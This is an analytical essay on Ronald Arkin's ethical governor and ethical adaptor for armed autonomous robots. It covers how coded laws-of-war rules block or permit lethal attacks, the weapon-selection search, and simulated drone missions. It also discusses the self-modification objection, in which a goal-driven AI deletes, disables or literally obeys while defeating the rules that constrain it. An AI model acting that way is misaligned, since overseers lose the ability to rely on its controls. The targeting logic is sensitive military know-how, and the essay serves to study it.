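# Arkin's ethical governor for military robots and the self-modification objection

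## Arkin's project and the doubt about fixed ethical rules

The ethical governor is a software component for armed robots. It checks each use of lethal force proposed by the robot's other software against coded rules and blocks any that the rules do not allow. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed it between 2006 and 2009 with US Army funding, as part of a larger architecture meant to keep autonomous weapons within the laws of war. He and his students built prototypes of most of that architecture, but only in simulation.

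Here, "autonomous" means only that people have delegated some decisions to a machine they programmed. In a chapter for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017), Arkin contrasts this roboticist's sense with the philosopher's, which implies free will and moral agency. A commander still gives the robot its mission, but within that mission the robot picks a target and attacks it without a human starting or confirming the attack.

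### The project and its hypothesis

The Army Research Office, which funds scientific research for the Army, awarded the project $290,000 over three years, according to Georgia Tech's *Robot Ethics Proposal Funded By DoD* (2006). The university expected three results. Robots might come to act more humanely than people do under great stress, and the university cited the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison as its example of human conduct. Commanders in the field would get warnings about the ethical consequences of their tactics, and engineers would build accountability into the weapons from the start.

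The Army's interest was practical, since it expected armed unmanned systems to become extremely common. Its 2007 call for proposals, partly reproduced in Briggs (2010), *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of course slides on Arkin's work, wanted a human operator to keep the final decision on each target but also asked bidders to consider fully autonomous attacks. Arkin saw pressure toward autonomy because robots have to keep working when the enemy cuts their radio link, and because humans decide slowly compared with the machines they are supposed to direct. He was also motivated partly by conscience, saying in an October 2007 HistoryNet interview that he had helped create this technology as a young man and had to bear some responsibility for it.

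In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin is convinced that robots can come to obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly in battle. He gives six reasons. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. Its sensors may eventually be better than human eyes and ears. It feels no fear or anger. It can avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to interpret new information to fit what they already believe, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could record and report what they do, which might restrain them.

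The point about self-preservation is probably the strongest of the six, because it requires only an owner willing to lose an expensive machine and no new invention, while the points about sensors and speed are forecasts.

Arkin had data on the human side of the comparison from a 2006 Surgeon General's Office report on the battlefield ethics of American soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About one in ten said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants, which fits Arkin's argument about emotion.

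Human soldiers sometimes set a low standard, which makes the hypothesis easier to believe, but there was no comparable evidence about robots. Arkin listed the lack of perception software good enough to tell combatants from noncombatants among his "daunting problems", and in 2017 he still thought ethical autonomy was a decade or two away from the battlefield. In a later talk, which the U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot* covers, he posed the hypothesis as a question and asked only that scientists treat it as a research topic.

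### The opinion survey

The project also studied what people thought of such weapons. In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin (2007) report an online survey with 430 usable responses. Of the respondents, 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, 66% wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 59% thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical.

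Moshkina and Arkin concede that the sample behind these percentages does not represent the wider population, and they ran statistical tests only on the roboticists. 54% of respondents had experience in robotics research, and the typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties. The researchers recruited through robotics newsletters and conferences, internet newsgroups, magazine articles and Arkin's own talks, and most participants had to ask for a link to the survey. They also e-mailed 268 state politicians in Georgia and Oregon and received 13 replies. Another 87 people began the survey but did not finish it. Many stopped where the questions about lethal robots started, which Moshkina and Arkin attribute to discomfort with the subject. If they are right, the survey may understate opposition to these robots.

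### The rules a robot would have to obey

The laws of war are international rules, including the Geneva Conventions, on whom and what a military may attack and how much force it may use. For instance, they forbid attacking a soldier who has surrendered. Rules of engagement are orders for a particular mission that specify when force is allowed or required. They must comply with the laws of war and are often much more restrictive. A drone might have orders to attack enemy convoys and tanks, but only inside zones that commanders marked out before takeoff.

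Three principles from the laws of war recur in Arkin's work, and Arkin, Wagner and colleagues briefly define each in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Discrimination is the ability to tell combatants from everyone else, including fighters who are wounded or have surrendered. A man with a rifle on a hillside may be a guerrilla or a farmer guarding his goats.

Proportionality, in their wording, means using no more force than the military objective requires. The test in treaty law is slightly different and compares the civilian harm an attacker expects with the military advantage the attacker hopes to gain. Destroying an occupied apartment block to kill one sniper would ordinarily fail both tests.

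Military necessity means that an attack must bring some military advantage. Shelling an empty barracks that the enemy will never use again brings none. Arkin's prototype uses the term slightly differently, to mean the importance of destroying a particular target, rated on a scale from 1 to 5.

Some of these rules are much easier to code than others. A program can check whether a target lies inside a marked zone by comparing coordinates. Identifying a man on a hillside as a guerrilla requires perception, and deciding how many civilian deaths are acceptable to destroy a bridge requires judgment, which somebody has to turn into numbers before the robot takes off.

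### How the robot works, and where the ethics goes

Arkin's design extends a standard kind of robot software called a hybrid deliberative/reactive architecture. The deliberative part is a planner that works slowly from a mission and a map. The reactive part runs beneath it and consists of quick behaviors that each turn a stimulus directly into a response. In a simple example from Briggs, the robot stops if it detects an obstacle and otherwise drives ahead.

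In Arkin's notation a behavior β takes a stimulus s and returns a response r. Each stimulus is a pair (p, λ), where p is the class that perception assigns to an object, such as "combatant", and λ is the certainty of that classification. If λ falls below a threshold τ, the behavior returns no response at all. Many behaviors run at the same time, so the software weights their responses and merges them into one action:

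ρ = C(G × B(S))

Here S stands for all the current stimuli, B for the behaviors, G for their weights, or gains, and C for the function that merges the results. The output, ρ, is the single action the robot is about to carry out, and the part of the software that produces it is called the behavioral controller. On an armed robot, some possible values of ρ are lethal, and some of those are unlawful.

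Arkin's architecture adds four components to this machinery. The ethical governor checks each proposed use of lethal force against the coded rules and blocks any that breaks them. Ethical behavioral control would write the limits into each behavior, so that none proposes an unlawful attack. The ethical adaptor raises a number that stands for "guilt" after the robot causes unexpected harm, and switches off weapons as the number grows. The responsibility advisor makes operators accept responsibility before a mission and again when they override the governor. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) presents a prototype of the advisor.

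The governor takes its name from James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within a safe speed. Briggs extends the comparison by likening ethical behavioral control to not putting too much coal in the engine in the first place.

Nobody on the project built that second component, ethical behavioral control, and Arkin called its design "initial thoughts". Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the Army, describes working prototypes of the governor, the adaptor and the responsibility advisor, which ran in MissionLab, his laboratory's software for planning and simulating robot missions. The project tested the governor on a simulated fixed-wing drone. Without ethical behavioral control, the prototype's behavioral controller can propose an unlawful attack, and the governor is the only component that compares the attack with the laws of war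 before the weapon fires.

### Machine ethics and the self-modification objection

Arkin's work belongs to machine ethics, the field that tries to make machines able to reason ethically, or at least to follow a moral code. His survey of the field for UNODA covers undersea vehicles that check their plans for ethical violations, a small humanoid robot for eldercare that ranks its possible actions by the duties they satisfy or violate, and British work on formally verifying that an unmanned aircraft picks the most ethical plan available. Arkin and other colleagues have also adapted the governor for medicine, where it prompts a robot to step in when relations between a Parkinson's patient and a caregiver go wrong.

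Arkin lists the field's well-known difficulties. Ethical principles are abstract, and their conditions are imprecise and mean different things in different settings. Even when a principle clearly applies, the action it calls for may be vague. Principles also conflict, often with no agreed way to settle the matter. A designer must also first choose which ethical theory to use. Arkin avoids this choice by using the laws of war, which most states have already signed up to. Using them probably eases the other difficulties too, because lawyers have spent more than a century making them specific. For these reasons, the laws of war are about as favorable a case for coded ethics as anyone could pick.

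Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have raised a different doubt, the self-modification objection, which would apply even if the rules were perfect. A machine that pursues a goal and can change its own program or build successors has a reason to get rid of any rule that keeps it from the goal. It might delete or disable the rule, or obey it literally while defeating its purpose, and a more capable machine will be better at both.

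The self-modification objection does not seem, at first, to apply to Arkin's robot. People wrote its rules and coded its behaviors by hand, and the simulated drone could not edit either. Arkin does not seem to have worried much about robots modifying themselves. When an interviewer for HistoryNet asked whether it was risky to let robots learn, he asked whether the interviewer meant "a robot uprising sort of thing".

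But in the same interview Arkin said that robots were already learning new behavior and could learn what makes a better target. His list of unsolved problems also included how to adapt the set of ethical constraints itself after a violation. A later version of the machine could therefore have been less fixed than the prototype, in the controller that proposes attacks and perhaps even in the rules. Does the objection apply to a narrow machine whose ethical rules do not change through learning, and if so, through which part of the machine?

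## How the governor permits or blocks an attack

To see which part of the machine the objection could apply to, we need to know what the governor checks and what other parts have already worked out for it. Following one proposed attack from start to finish shows both. Suppose an armed drone finds an enemy convoy, and its behavioral controller produces a response, ρ, that would drop a bomb on the vehicles. The command goes to the governor before it can reach the hardware that releases the bomb. Arkin put the governor there as a bottleneck, so that any use of a weapon is reviewed before the robot carries it out.

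### The condition a response has to meet

Arkin writes P for the set of all possible responses. He divides the lethal ones into an ethical set, P_l-ethical, and an unethical set, P_l-unethical, and requires that

∀ρ: ρ ∉ P_l-unethical

The robot may not carry out any response in the unethical set. The governor enforces this at the last step before action. It permits a lethal response that belongs to P_l-ethical and replaces any other lethal response with the null response, written ø, so the robot does not fire. It also notifies the planner, which can then look for another way to attack or change the mission, and alerts the operator to the rule involved. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) added a further option, in which the governor replaces the attack with an acceptable alternative.

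"Ethical" has a technical meaning in this formula. In the definition that Briggs quotes from Arkin's 2009 book, lethal behaviors count as ethical if they satisfy the coded rules in every situation the robot can discern. An attack that no military lawyer would approve can therefore satisfy the formula if the code leaves out a rule or the software mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier.

### Turning the scene into true-or-false statements

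The governor works in two stages, which Arkin calls evidential reasoning and constraint application. Evidential reasoning turns large amounts of data into short logical statements, and constraint application checks those statements against the coded rules.

A module called the evidence generator takes in the proposed response, the output of the robot's perception, information about the target and the mission's geographical limits. It is also designed to access outside intelligence through the Global Information Grid, the US military's information-sharing network. It produces assertions such as "target is discriminated" (perception has identified it with enough certainty), "target within kill zone" (it is inside an area where the robot's orders allow attacks) and "target in proximity to a medical facility". It posts these on a "blackboard", a shared memory that the rule-checking software reads.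 The generator recomputes the evidence each time the controller sends a new response.

This stage discards most of the information about uncertainty. People set the threshold τ for each class of object before the mission, and the rule check receives only the result of comparing a target's certainty, λ, with it. If the threshold is 0.9, the rule check receives the same result for a certainty of 0.91 as for 0.99. Arkin intended to add a method, probably a probabilistic one, for updating the identification with outside intelligence, but his team had not chosen one when it described the prototype. If a target stays below the threshold, the design lets the robot maneuver to get a better look instead of firing.

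In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) surveyed the main systems that reason explicitly about ethics and found that only the governors were explicitly described as using one reasoner to prepare the evidence and another to decide. They also found that researchers had put much less work into preparing the evidence than into making the decision. In the published case studies, the evidence stage was either very simple or absent, in which case an outside source supplied the facts in the right form.

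### The format of a coded rule

Each rule is a small record in a database. The example that Arkin's team published in full is the prohibition that protects cultural property:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | A ban on attacking cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
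| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The format also has a field that classifies each rule by legal principle, which serves only to order the rules for testing. The origin and the two descriptions let an operator read why the governor blocked an attack. The decision depends on the rule's type, whether the rule is active, and its logical form.

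The law forbids attacks on cultural property, while the code more broadly forbids attacks on any identified target near a landmark. The code's rule also protects landmarks from near misses, but somebody has to decide how near is too near and which places count as landmarks, and the governor has no access to the reasons for those decisions.

The prohibition applies only if both halves of its logical form are true. The first half is false for an unidentified group, so this rule alone would not stop an attack on such a group standing beside a mosque. Another part of the procedure prevents that attack by excluding any target that perception has not identified with enough certainty. The rules are therefore safe only with the procedure that runs them, and anyone who reused the database in another program would have to know that.

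The prototype's rules are in propositional logic, the simplest kind, in which statements are either true or false and combine through AND, OR and NOT. Early designs mentioned deontic logic, which has special operators for what an agent must and may do. Arkin and colleagues later explained that a military robot can do without deontic logic because the laws of war and the rules of engagement state fairly clearly which actions they forbid or require. They said it would suit healthcare better. A small Lisp interpreter evaluates the rules, and the team thought something more sophisticated could replace it.

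Arkin's governor stores its rules in two places. Long-term memory holds the prohibitions from the laws of war, which stay the same from mission to mission and can be changed only with "two-key permission". Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, which can forbid attacks (prohibitions) or require them (obligations). The military can switch a rule on or off for a particular mission using the rule's activity field, which also records operator overrides.

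As a result, every obligation to attack comes from the mission's commanders. The laws of war can only take options away from the robot.

### Prohibitions before obligations

A module called the constraint marshaller fetches all active rules from both memories and hands them to the interpreter. The check runs only while the robot has authorization to use lethal force, military necessity exists and somebody has accepted responsibility for the mission. It then proceeds in this order:

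1. If perception has not identified the target with enough certainty, the robot does not attack.
2. The interpreter tests every active prohibition. If even one is true, the governor blocks the attack.
3. The interpreter tests the active obligations. If none is true, the governor blocks the attack, even though no rule forbids it.
4. If the attack has survived so far, the governor searches for a weapon and a release position that keep the damage proportionate to the importance of the target.

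If F₁ to Fₘ are the active prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ the active obligations, an attack gets past the third step only if

(NOT F₁ AND … AND NOT Fₘ) AND (O₁ OR … OR Oₙ)

is true. One prohibition is enough to block the attack, and one obligation is enough to satisfy the other half. The two halves never trade off. A commander could give the robot ten separate orders to destroy a convoy, and a single active prohibition would still outweigh them all.

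This makes the robot stricter than the law in one respect. The laws of war allow a soldier to attack many targets without requiring it, but Arkin's robot may attack them only if the mission rules require it. If a commander loaded no obligations, the robot could not fire, so a gap in the mission rules leads to inaction. A missing prohibition is more dangerous, because the governor treats anything that isn't prohibited as acceptable at that step.

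The name "obligation" is slightly misleading, because in practice an obligation works as a permission that the controller needs for an attack it has already chosen. The governor does not start attacks, and its interpreter tests obligations only after a lethal response has arrived. If the controller never proposes to bomb the convoy, an active obligation to engage convoys will not make the governor fire.

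If a prohibition blocks the attack because a target the robot identified earlier has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies that person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take the person prisoner. If a prohibition blocks the attack for any other reason, the robot reports the refusal, replans and continues the mission.

### The search for a weapon

Once an attack is permitted, the governor's collateral damage estimator deals with how to carry it out. A missile and a 500-pound bomb aimed at the same truck can have very different consequences for the people nearby. Arkin based the estimator on the principle of double intention from the philosopher Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*. An older doctrine, double effect, excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, provided they are not disproportionate. Walzer also requires the attacker to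 deliberately try to reduce them. The robot does this by searching through the available weapons and the positions from which it could release them. Arkin's team expected this search to consider more options than a typical soldier would.

The simulated drone could choose among a chain gun, Hellfire missiles and two kinds of 500-pound bomb, the GBU-12 and the GBU-38. For each weapon the team made up a set of figures. These are the ones for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

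| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Combatant casualty radius | Noncombatant casualty radius | Structural damage radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The search has to choose between options as different as a Hellfire and the bomb. On these figures, the bomb is four and a half times as likely to destroy the convoy, but it endangers noncombatants over an area 10,000 times as large, nearly half a square mile.

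It begins with the most effective weapon and goes through every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards any position that would violate a prohibition, for instance because the blast would reach a hospital. For each remaining position it adds up what the code calls "carnage", an estimate of the damage to buildings and of the casualties among noncombatants, combatants and friendly troops, and it keeps the position with the lowest total. Then it checks whether that total is acceptable for a target of this importance, using a table that the team also made up:

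| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

If the damage is acceptable, the search stops and returns the weapon and position. If the damage is too high, or if every position violated a prohibition, the search starts again with a less effective weapon. When no weapons remain, the search returns a failure and the governor blocks the attack.

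The table simplifies the treaty-law test of proportionality, and it works only if people have already rated the target and decided where "low" damage ends and "medium" begins. A rating of 5 removes the limit on collateral damage, leaving the prohibitions as the only protection for civilians. Levels 3 and 4 are identical, which suggests that the team wanted a working example more than a carefully considered scale.

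The order in which the governor tries weapons also matters, because it stops at the first one that passes. It finds the least destructive position for that weapon but does not check whether a smaller weapon would do less harm. It therefore chooses a bomb that causes "low" damage over a missile that would cause none, as long as the target's rating permits low damage. This seems to fall short of Walzer's principle, which Arkin and colleagues describe as a demand to reduce noncombatant casualties as far as possible. Reversing the order, or comparing the best position for every weapon, would come closer to meeting that demand, but the robot would then more often use weapons that are likely to fail to achieve their purpose.

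In the outline of the whole procedure that Arkin's team published in 2009, the instruction to optimize proportionality led directly to the instruction to engage the target, with no branch for a failed weapon search. In the 2012 version, if the robot cannot achieve proportionality, it does not engage and continues the mission. The team's 2009 account of the weapon search already had the governor block the attack after a failure, so the revision probably corrected the outline without changing the prototype's behavior.

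The governor sends its decision to the lethality permitter, which sits between the behavioral controller and the robot's actuators, the hardware that moves the aircraft and releases its weapons. If the governor approves the attack, the permitter lets it proceed with the weapon and position that the search selected. If the permitter receives a suppression message, it makes the response nonlethal, which in the prototype means that the drone resumes its mission. The planner then receives a list of the rules the attack failed to satisfy, so that the robot or a human commander can try something else.

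### A funeral and a convoy

The team tried the governor on a series of simulated missions and described two in detail. In both, a fixed-wing drone flies a set route to hunt for enemy troops, small convoys and tanks, which it may attack only inside two kill zones. It carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The team rated the military necessity of the targets at 2, so the table permits low collateral damage at most. The behavioral controller is set to attack every enemy target it identifies. The team chose this crude setting so that the governor would have attacks to block, and expected a robot in real use to have a more restrained controller.

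In one mission the drone finds a muster, or gathering, of enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator records that the target is a muster, that perception has identified it ("discriminated" it), that it is inside a kill zone, and that it is near a cultural landmark, since the team counted the cemetery as one. This last fact triggers the cultural-property prohibition. The governor blocks the attack without checking the obligations or searching for a weapon, and reports the reason.

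The team modeled this scenario loosely on a real event. In July 2006 the US military photographed a group of Taliban insurgents in Afghanistan. CBS News reported that the military said it had watched the group for a considerable time and concluded that the insurgents were in a cemetery, probably holding a funeral. According to NBC News, Army officers had wanted to fire missiles from a Predator drone, but their rules of engagement barred attacks on cemeteries.

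The real and simulated decisions had the same outcome, but the people in Afghanistan had to work out over time what they were looking at, while the simulated governor received the cemetery as a labeled landmark. The legal basis also differed. NBC reported that the ban came from the rules of engagement, while the simulation applied a rule from the laws of war whose text covers historic monuments and buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. Whether that rule covers an ordinary cemetery is open to interpretation, and the team decided this before the simulation started.

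In the other, harder mission, the drone identifies an enemy convoy with a hospital a short distance to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition is true at first. Unlike the rule for cultural landmarks, the rule that protects hospitals evidently does not forbid an attack merely because a hospital is nearby. An obligation to engage enemy convoys is true, so the governor moves to the weapon search.

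The search rejects a release position for the GBU-12 from which the blast would damage the hospital, because this would violate a prohibition. It must also avoid damaging the apartment building, because the convoy is not important enough to justify so much harm. It finds a position from which the bomb damages neither building and the estimate of noncombatant casualties stays low. The governor then permits the attack, although the people in the taxi might still die. The team reported this, explaining that no release position eliminated noncombatant casualties and that the target's rating allowed limited collateral damage.

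The taxi case shows how the order of the search can increase the risk to noncombatants. The drone also carried Hellfires, which by the team's figures endanger noncombatants only within 20 feet. A Hellfire might have spared the taxi, but with a much smaller chance of destroying the convoy. Under the published procedure, the search would have stopped before trying one because the bomb had already passed the governor's checks.

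The building check also gives less protection than it appears to. The bomb's structural damage radius is 500 feet, but its noncombatant casualty radius is 2,000 feet, so a building can escape damage while its residents are well inside the area where people may be hurt. No prohibition covers those residents, so their safety depends on the casualty estimate and the necessity table.

### How much two scripted missions prove

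Together the two missions test most of the governor's functions. The governor blocks one attack on legal grounds and permits the other after modifying it, so the team showed that the software can distinguish between the two cases. The controller's orders were to attack everything, so nothing in the robot except the governor would have prevented the attack on the funeral.

The two scenarios are weak evidence that such a robot would obey the laws of war. Tolmeijer et al. (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, class example scenarios as informal evaluation, which gives a first indication of how a system functions but does not cover every situation or fully measure its performance. A few scenarios chosen by the designers cannot provide an error rate, and neither of these involves mixed evidence or a question on which lawyers would disagree.

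The missions also assumed accurate target discrimination, which Arkin considered the most difficult part of the problem. Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies make this assumption and supply the appropriate information as part of the scenario. Arkin and colleagues stated the assumption explicitly and conceded in 2012 that discrimination of this quality was beyond the state of the art in most situations. Park, in *Ronald C. Arkin*, a synopsis of the 2009 book, also describes Arkin's argument as starting from a hypothetical situation in which all the other necessary technology exists. The simulations therefore test whether the governor draws the right conclusion from correct facts, which is a fair first test.

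Better evidence was possible for part of the governor. Its rules combine a limited number of true-or-false statements, so a program could in principle check every combination. Twenty statements produce just over a million combinations, which a computer can easily handle. Researchers have since done comparable work on other systems using model checking, in which software exhaustively checks whether a program meets a specification. Dennis and Fisher describe using it to confirm that ETHAN, a system that picks among plans for an unmanned aircraft, violates an ethical principle only when every other available plan is worse.

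Even a complete proof would cover only the step from the statements to the governor's decision. As Tolmeijer et al. note, proofs of this kind assume that a correct specification already exists. A model checker could confirm that the governor never permits an attack when "target in proximity to a cultural landmark" is set to true, but not that the statement is set to true whenever there is a mosque next to the target.

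### A bolt-on component, and the alternative inside the behaviors

Arkin's team described the governor as largely a "bolt-on component" between the robot's existing software and its actuators. It is technically in the deliberative part of the architecture, but the team treated it as separate because it needs so little contact with the planner. It could even work on a purely reactive robot, which has no planner. An engineer can therefore add it to a robot that somebody else designed without rewriting the robot's existing behaviors.

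Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, credit Arkin with introducing the governor to autonomous systems and call the idea of a distinct constraining entity very appealing. Keeping the governor separate also helps with testing, because engineers can verify the ethical reasoning on its own and test the accuracy of perception separately. Alan Winfield's group in Bristol later built a "consequence engine", which simulates the outcome of each possible action, including what nearby people would do, and scores the results.

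Some recent governors combine explicit rules with machine learning. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes one for robots that handle objects, in which a learned component assesses ethical risk and a symbolic component verifies the decision. The paper argues that purely rule-based designs may adapt poorly to uncertain environments. The drawback is that part of the ethical check is learned, whereas people wrote all of it in Arkin's prototype.

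A separate check at the end of the process can mostly only veto or adjust what the controller proposes. Dennis and Fisher call such systems reactive and argue that a machine sometimes needs to propose a better course of action itself. Arkin's governor does this to a small extent when it selects a different weapon or release position, and it can request a new plan from the planner, but it cannot decide that the drone should warn the taxi driver.

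The governor also judges each attack separately. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticizes governors in general for evaluating only individual actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of a machine's deviations over a longer period. Arkin's drone might make twenty attacks in a day, each causing "low" collateral damage, and all of them could pass the necessity table because it doesn't add up their damage. Arkin's architecture keeps a running total in the adaptor, which works separately from the governor's check.

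Ethical behavioral control, which the project never built, would move the rules further upstream, into the robot's individual behaviors. Briggs gives the formal condition, which applies to each behavior βᵢ and every stimulus sⱼ:

∀sⱼ: βᵢ(sⱼ) → rᵢⱼ, where rᵢⱼ ∉ R_l-unethical

Here rᵢⱼ is the response of that one behavior, and R_l-unethical is the set of unlawful lethal responses that behaviors might produce. A behavior for attacking convoys, for example, would contain its own limits on where and when it may propose an attack. Arkin expected the method to need more research before anyone could formalize it well enough for general use.

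Even a finished version would probably not have made the governor redundant. The condition covers each behavior separately, but the robot acts on the merged result of many. One behavior might propose a lawful bomb release while another steers the drone away from ground fire. Each response is acceptable alone, but together they could release the bomb from a position that puts the hospital inside the blast. Only a check on the merged response, ρ, would catch this, and the governor performs that check. If the behaviors did meet the condition, a mistake in the governor would matter less, because fewer unlawful attacks would reach it.

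## How the adaptor restricts the robot after unexpected harm

The governor permits an attack based on a damage forecast, which can be wrong. After each attack, the ethical adaptor compares the actual damage with the forecast. If the damage was worse, the adaptor adds to a running total that Arkin's team called guilt. As the total grows, the robot loses the use of its weapons one class at a time, starting with the most destructive.

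Arkin and his graduate student Patrick Ulam presented a prototype of the adaptor in *An ethical adaptor* (2009), and Arkin and colleagues described it again in 2012. "Guilt" is only the name of a variable, and the team stated that the robot feels nothing. In the psychology they drew on, guilt concerns a particular act and can change a person's behavior, whereas shame condemns the whole person. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin similarly describes the adaptor's purpose as making the event that caused the guilt less likely to recur.

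Arkin reported to the Army that 49% of respondents to the project's opinion survey thought guilt would be beneficial in a military robot and 59% thought sympathy would be, while 75% opposed anger. The team left out compassion because it found few models to build on, and argued that a robot that obeys the laws of war already shows compassion in its conduct.

### What counts as unexpected

Criticism from an operator or from friendly troops can raise the total. So can the robot's own assessment, which starts automatically after it uses a weapon. The robot combines its sensor data with reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence, and estimates three kinds of damage: noncombatant casualties, friendly casualties and structural damage to civilian property. For each kind i, the adaptor takes the observed damage dᵢ and the forecast d̂ᵢ, which the governor's collateral damage estimator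 made before the attack. It adds guilt if

dᵢ − d̂ᵢ > tᵢ

Here tᵢ is the error the designers will tolerate. If they set it to zero for noncombatant casualties, every casualty beyond the forecast counts.

The adaptor adds no guilt for harm that the robot forecast correctly. If the estimator forecasts two civilian deaths and two civilians die, the difference is zero and the adaptor adds nothing. A long series of attacks that each pass the governor's check with "low" damage also adds no guilt if the forecasts were right. The adaptor's running total is therefore a record of bad forecasts, and it does not limit how much harm the robot may do over a mission.

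Arkin's team wanted guilt to result only from unintentional effects. Under the doctrine of double effect, civilian deaths that an attacker foresees can also be unintentional, so the adaptor's test covers only some of the harm that fits the team's description.

### The formula for guilt

Once an attack has failed the comparison, the adaptor has to decide how much guilt to add. The team adapted a model by the psychologists Smits and De Boeck, which estimates the probability P that a person feels guilty in a given situation:

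ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(β − θ)

The adaptor keeps the right-hand side but uses it as an amount instead of converting it to a probability:

Guilt = a(β − θ)

- β is the guilt-inducing power of the situation, which grows with the harm.
- θ is the robot's guilt threshold, which somebody sets at the start of the mission. A higher θ means less guilt for the same harm.
- a is a scaling factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the importance of the mission. The prototype uses 1 for low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.

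The adaptor calculates β by multiplying each of four measures of harm by a weight, σ, and adding up the results. It also adds a term τ that comes from operator input, which is presumably how human criticism enters the total. These are the weights and the amounts of harm in the team's published example:

| Kind of harm | Weight (σ) | Amount | Contribution to β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
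| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what military necessity allows | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what military necessity allows | 25 | 1 | 25 |

### Two attacks by a simulated helicopter

In the example, an unmanned helicopter patrols between two kill zones on a mission of medium importance. It carries GBU bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun, each in its own weapon class. The maximum level of guilt is 100.

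The helicopter finds an enemy unit in the first kill zone and bombs it, having forecast no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Troops nearby then discover that the bomb killed two noncombatants, and the robot itself detects that it badly damaged a civilian building. The adaptor calculates

0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

This exceeds the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor switches them off for the rest of the mission. The Hellfires and the chain gun still work. When the helicopter finds another target in the second kill zone, it has to use a Hellfire, which again hurts more noncombatants than it had forecast. Guilt reaches the maximum, and the adaptor switches off every weapon. The helicopter can stay in the field, but only for work such as reconnaissance.

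The team writes the final cut-off as a rule:

IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ø

V_guilt is the current guilt total and Max_guilt is the maximum. P_l-ethical is the set of lethal responses the governor may permit, and ø means that this set is empty. When V_guilt exceeds Max_guilt, the governor therefore cannot permit any attack, even one that would otherwise be lawful. The robot also cannot receive permission-to-fire, the true-or-false variable that enables its weapons.

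The governor's weapon search tries the most effective weapon first. Switching off the bombs partly makes up for this, because the search then starts with the Hellfire, which endangers noncombatants over a far smaller area.

A smaller weapon helps only if the size of the blast caused the unexpected harm. If the robot had mistaken a wedding party for a gathering of soldiers, a chain gun could also kill the guests.

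### How far to trust the numbers

One term in the calculation, 0 × ∞, is undefined in ordinary arithmetic. There were no friendly casualties, and their weight is infinite so that a single one causes maximum guilt. Arkin and colleagues treat the term as zero, which is clearly what they meant.

A programmer could not safely copy the formula. In the arithmetic most computers use for decimals, 0 × ∞ produces a special value meaning "not a number", and any test of whether that value exceeds a threshold is false. The total would stay undefined from then on, so the adaptor would never switch off a weapon. The prototype must have handled this case separately, since it did switch off the bombs. A separate rule that sets guilt to the maximum after any friendly casualty would avoid the problem.

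The third line of the table uses a value of 1, although the team defines this measure as a number of casualties and two people died. The 1 seems to stand for one step on a scale of damage, from the forecast of "none" to the result of "low". Counting people would have produced 95.25, leaving the helicopter within five points of losing all its weapons after a single bomb.

The example also leaves out θ and τ, which means both were zero. A θ of 60 would have reduced the guilt from the first attack to 12.75. Whoever sets θ before the mission can therefore make the adaptor much less sensitive without changing the weights.

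The team assigned the weights arbitrarily and called them illustrative placeholders, so it would be unfair to read much moral meaning into the gap between 25 for a building and 50 for casualties. The team was more deliberate in scaling the result by the mission's importance. The same bomb would have added 77 on a low-importance mission and 38.5 on a high-importance one, and the team explains that significant collateral damage is acceptable on high-priority missions without much guilt.

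An unexpected death is evidence that the robot's forecasts are wrong, and that evidence is just as strong on an important mission as on a minor one. The loss from disarming a robot is greater when the mission matters more, which is a reason to restrict it less, but the governor already accounts for importance by permitting more damage to reach an important target.

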